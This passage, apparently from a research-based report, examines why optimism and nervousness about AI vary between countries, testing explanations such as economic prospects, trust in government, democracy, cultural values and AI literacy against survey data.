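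A better test would use a measure of economic prospects that doesn't depend on people's opinion of AI. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) include a small test of this kind in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, a study mainly about knowledge. They averaged four items from Ipsos's first wave, including the optimism item, into a score for each of 27 countries. After controlling for development and AI expertise, they found no detectable relationship between this score and GDP growth. An extra point of growth went with a score only 0.4 points higher, with a standard error of 0.7. However, GDP growth is a crude measure of people's economic hopes, and 27 countries are too few to analyze many variables at once.

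Income has a different problem as an explanation, because its relationship with attitudes to AI is negative between countries but positive within them. Tully and colleagues found that more developed countries were less positive about AI. A difference of 0.1 on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a score about 8 points lower. When they split the index into its parts, schooling accounted for most of this difference and income for almost none. Within countries, however, richer and better-educated people tend to be more positive about AI.

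Both patterns can be true. Within a country, income may indicate who is in a position to benefit from AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that 70% of higher-income workers said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 60% of those on middle incomes and 54% of those on low incomes. But the status-quo argument is then incomplete. If wanting change made people welcome AI, poorer people should be keener on it than richer people in the same country, and they aren't. Perhaps they want change but expect others to benefit.

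Sampling may also explain part of the pattern between countries, because the World Risk Poll, which uses probability samples, did not find that people in poorer regions were more hopeful about AI.

South Korea and Singapore don't fit easily with explanations based on income. Both are rich, so their people have a lot to lose from change, yet most people in both are optimistic. This may be because both countries became rich within living memory, and people there still associate new technology with getting richer. That is plausible, but an income-based explanation that can be adjusted so easily to fit exceptions is hard to prove wrong.

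Expectations about jobs match attitudes to AI in these countries better than income does. Stanford HAI reports that more than 60% of people in South Korea, Japan, India, Nigeria, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. In the United States and Canada, about two-thirds expected the opposite. People in Japan are only moderately optimistic about AI products but unusually calm about them, perhaps partly because they don't fear for jobs.

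### Trust in government

People have less reason to fear AI if they think their government will keep it under control. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries. The average was 54%, compared with 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. Ipsos suggests that low trust could explain some of the nervousness in the United States, and notes that trust is high in many of the countries where people are most excited about AI.

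Excitement and nervousness about AI are almost unrelated across countries, so a link between trust and excitement doesn't show that trust makes people less nervous. Indonesia is consistent with that idea, since far fewer people are nervous there than in the United States, but India is not. Indians were just as nervous as Americans, although Apeejay News' *65% Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly* puts trust in India at more than twice the American level.

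Pew asked a similar question in 25 countries and found that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). The share was highest in India and lowest in Greece. Few Indians told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, so India fits the trust account in this survey, though not in every poll.

The American figure also varies with the poll. In Pew's survey, as reported by IT-Online, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Ipsos's 31% is lower than the figure for either party, although both surveys were done in the first half of 2025. Republicans and Democrats differed even though they were judging the same regulators, under a Republican president, so their answers probably measure approval of the government as well as confidence in AI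 rules.

Even a strong correlation between trust and optimism would not show whether one causes the other. Trust in regulators may reassure people about AI, people who see little danger in AI may trust regulators because they think regulating it is easy, or general satisfaction with how the country is run may raise both.

Distrust of other people can also make AI more appealing, since someone who thinks officials are corrupt or employers are biased may prefer a machine. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, 54% of people trusted AI not to discriminate, while 45% trusted other people not to.

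A related explanation is the political system. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared each country's average acceptance of AI, meaning how far people approved of its use, with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. The acceptance data came from an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More democratic countries tended to be less accepting (*r* ≈ −0.70).

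Much of that relationship overlaps with other national differences. When Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for age, sex, education, GDP per capita and AI literacy, the estimated effect of democracy shrank by about two-thirds but remained statistically significant. The effect also held when they excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. On its own, the democracy score accounted for 35–40% of the higher acceptance in emerging economies.

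Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions by officials may object less to opaque decisions by machines, but they had no data on whether this happens. People under an authoritarian government might also hesitate to criticise a technology it promotes, even in an anonymous survey. The data also came from online panels, which are least representative in emerging economies. These countries are often less democratic too, so some of the apparent effect of democracy may come from sampling. India and South Korea, where governments regularly lose elections, are further exceptions.

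State messaging and media coverage could produce the same pattern, but there is little evidence on either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Only about 3% analysed news coverage and about 10% compared countries, while 28% covered the United States. None of the surveys described here recorded what respondents had seen or read about AI, so these surveys can't test the common suggestion that Chinese optimism comes from favourable coverage.

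### Culture and values

Cultural explanations are often circular. For example, positive attitudes to AI in China and Indonesia are taken as evidence that Asian culture favours AI, and that culture is then used to explain the same attitudes. Testing a cultural explanation requires measuring people's values separately from their nationality and their opinion of AI.

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues did this on a small scale by asking people in China and the United States to describe their ideal AI. European Americans thought it more important to control AI, while Chinese respondents thought it more important to feel connected to it. African Americans shared something with both groups, so the difference doesn't simply follow national borders. However, the results concern the AI people want, and someone who wants to feel connected to AI may still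 dislike the systems now available.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) is the largest test so far. It uses provisional data from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs, covering 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. The sample includes the United States, Canada, Japan, Indonesia, Thailand and Singapore, but not China, India or Britain. When asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57% of those who chose an answer said good.

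Flanders and Nungsari used 287 other survey items to train a statistical model to predict which answer people gave. The best single predictor was whether a person thought science and technology were making the world better. It was among the ten most useful predictors at least some of the time in all 24 samples, and no other item came close to that.

Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the science question, the figure was still 75%, because other answers contain much of the same information.

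Within most countries, optimism about science is a good predictor of who likes AI, but it poorly predicts how opinion of AI differs between countries. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the 24 samples into three groups by respondents' values, without using their opinions of AI. The last column of the table is a rough calculation that adds back people who had never heard of AI.

| Group | Said AI is good, among those who chose an answer (%) | Chose an answer rather than "not heard of AI" (%) | Said AI is good, counting those who hadn't heard of it (%) |
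|---|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional: Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7 | 82.5 | about 54 |
| Mixed: ten countries including Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Colombia | 57.3 | 87.0 | about 50 |
| Secular and liberal: ten including the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and Thailand | 61.0 | 94.2 | about 57 |

Of the 24 samples, Indonesia's had the least faith in science and the most favourable view of AI. Indonesians who were more optimistic about science were not detectably more likely to favour AI. In the American sample, someone one standard deviation above the country's average on science optimism was about 14 points more likely to favour it. When Flanders and Nungsari applied a model trained on the other 23 samples to Indonesia, it did little better than guessing. Positive views of AI seem to have different causes in Indonesia than in Sweden.

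The lead of Indonesia's group also depends on excluding people who had never heard of AI. Including them puts the group slightly below the one containing the United States. The question differs from Ipsos's, and countries within a group can differ widely, but the result casts more doubt on the idea that AI is simply more popular in poorer countries.

People's broader outlooks on life explained little of their opinion of AI. Flanders and Nungsari also sorted individuals into eleven types by their values and social position, and type accounted for less than 1% of the variation in opinion. The share with favourable views ranged from 49% of "religious social traditionalists" to 62% of "secular private-choice individualists", but it was about 61% in three other religious types. Flanders and Nungsari cite a 2025 study by Rice and Wu of 32,330 people in 20 economies, which also found that most individual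 characteristics had small effects.

The values data don't support a single Asian outlook either. Japan, Thailand and Singapore were grouped with the United States, and Indonesia with Egypt and Morocco, while Malaysia was in the mixed group. Japan is the clearest exception in the Ipsos figures too. Psychologists usually describe people in both Japan and China as seeing themselves as closely tied to others, but Japanese optimism is close to Britain's and far below China's. Asian enthusiasm also doesn't explain why Japan is much less nervous than Britain.

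The World Values Survey results on trust are mixed. People who thought others were trustworthy were more likely to favour AI. But after controlling for the other factors in the model, having more confidence in government than one's compatriots have could be associated with a slightly less favourable view. If confidence in the authorities were the main source of optimism, this association should have been clearly positive.

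### Knowledge of AI

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI usually like it more, because it seems magical to those who don't know how it works. Most people assume the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

They compared countries using a "talent" index that Tortoise Media, a British news company, compiled from data on AI job titles, programming activity and online courses. Across the 27 countries, people tended to be less positive about AI where the talent score was higher (*r* of about −0.60). A doubling of the talent score was associated with an average score about 6 points lower across the four Ipsos items, or about 4 points lower after they adjusted for development.

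But the index counts a country's specialists, who are a tiny part of its population, so it may mostly reflect the size of the country's technology industry. A country could have thousands of machine-learning engineers and a public that has barely heard of the subject.

Self-rated knowledge has the opposite relationship with opinion. In the same Ipsos wave, trust in companies that use AI tended to rise with claimed understanding. But self-rated knowledge can differ greatly from actual knowledge in international surveys. Most of Ipsos's Indian respondents claimed a good understanding of AI in that wave, three years before the Pew Research Center found that only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about it. The two samples were very different, and people may mean little by "good understanding".

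The evidence from individuals is better, because Tully and colleagues gave people multiple-choice tests. Among 234 undergraduates, those with lower scores were more willing to let a chatbot write their assignments. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, lower scorers were more willing to have AI instead of a person do various tasks, and more likely to find AI magical. In another study, lower scorers were more interested in AI products even though they were more afraid of AI and thought it less capable. People in India and Thailand gave similarly mixed answers, with majorities both excited and nervous.

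The finding reversed when tasks called for logic or calculation instead of seemingly human qualities such as humour, with more knowledgeable people preferring AI. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the study of 401 people that asked about actual use. People who scored lower on AI knowledge were clearly more likely to have tried AI image generators, website builders, productivity tools and health apps. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak and appeared only with certain statistical controls. Most people now mean chatbots when they talk about AI, so this weakens the case for applying the theory to national opinion.

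Singapore is also hard to explain this way, because its AI use is among the heaviest in the world and AI is therefore unlikely to seem like magic there.

### Which explanations fit together

Economic hope and trust in government could easily both help explain optimism about AI. Expecting growth and new jobs may make people excited, while trusting regulators may make them less nervous. Indonesians and Singaporeans have high levels of both hope and trust. Indians also have high trust, on Ipsos's figures, but are nervous anyway, so something else must worry them. Faith in science could add to either explanation by accounting for disagreement among people within most countries.

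Other pairs of explanations lead to opposite predictions. Teaching people how AI works should make them more optimistic if familiarity breeds optimism, but should often make them less so if Tully and colleagues are right. A corruption scandal should make AI less popular if people welcome it because they trust the institutions overseeing it, but more popular if they see it as a substitute for bad officials. And if optimism comes from the hope of changing the status quo, poorer people should be more optimistic than richer people in the same country, but they are less optimistic.

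The most quoted comparisons don't help much in choosing between these explanations. Indonesia is poorer and less democratic than Canada, and its people trust their government more on AI, so several theories predict the gap equally well. South Korea is more informative. It is rich, democratic and highly educated, so most of these theories predict that its people would be sceptical, yet most of them are optimistic about AI and expect it to create more jobs than it destroys.
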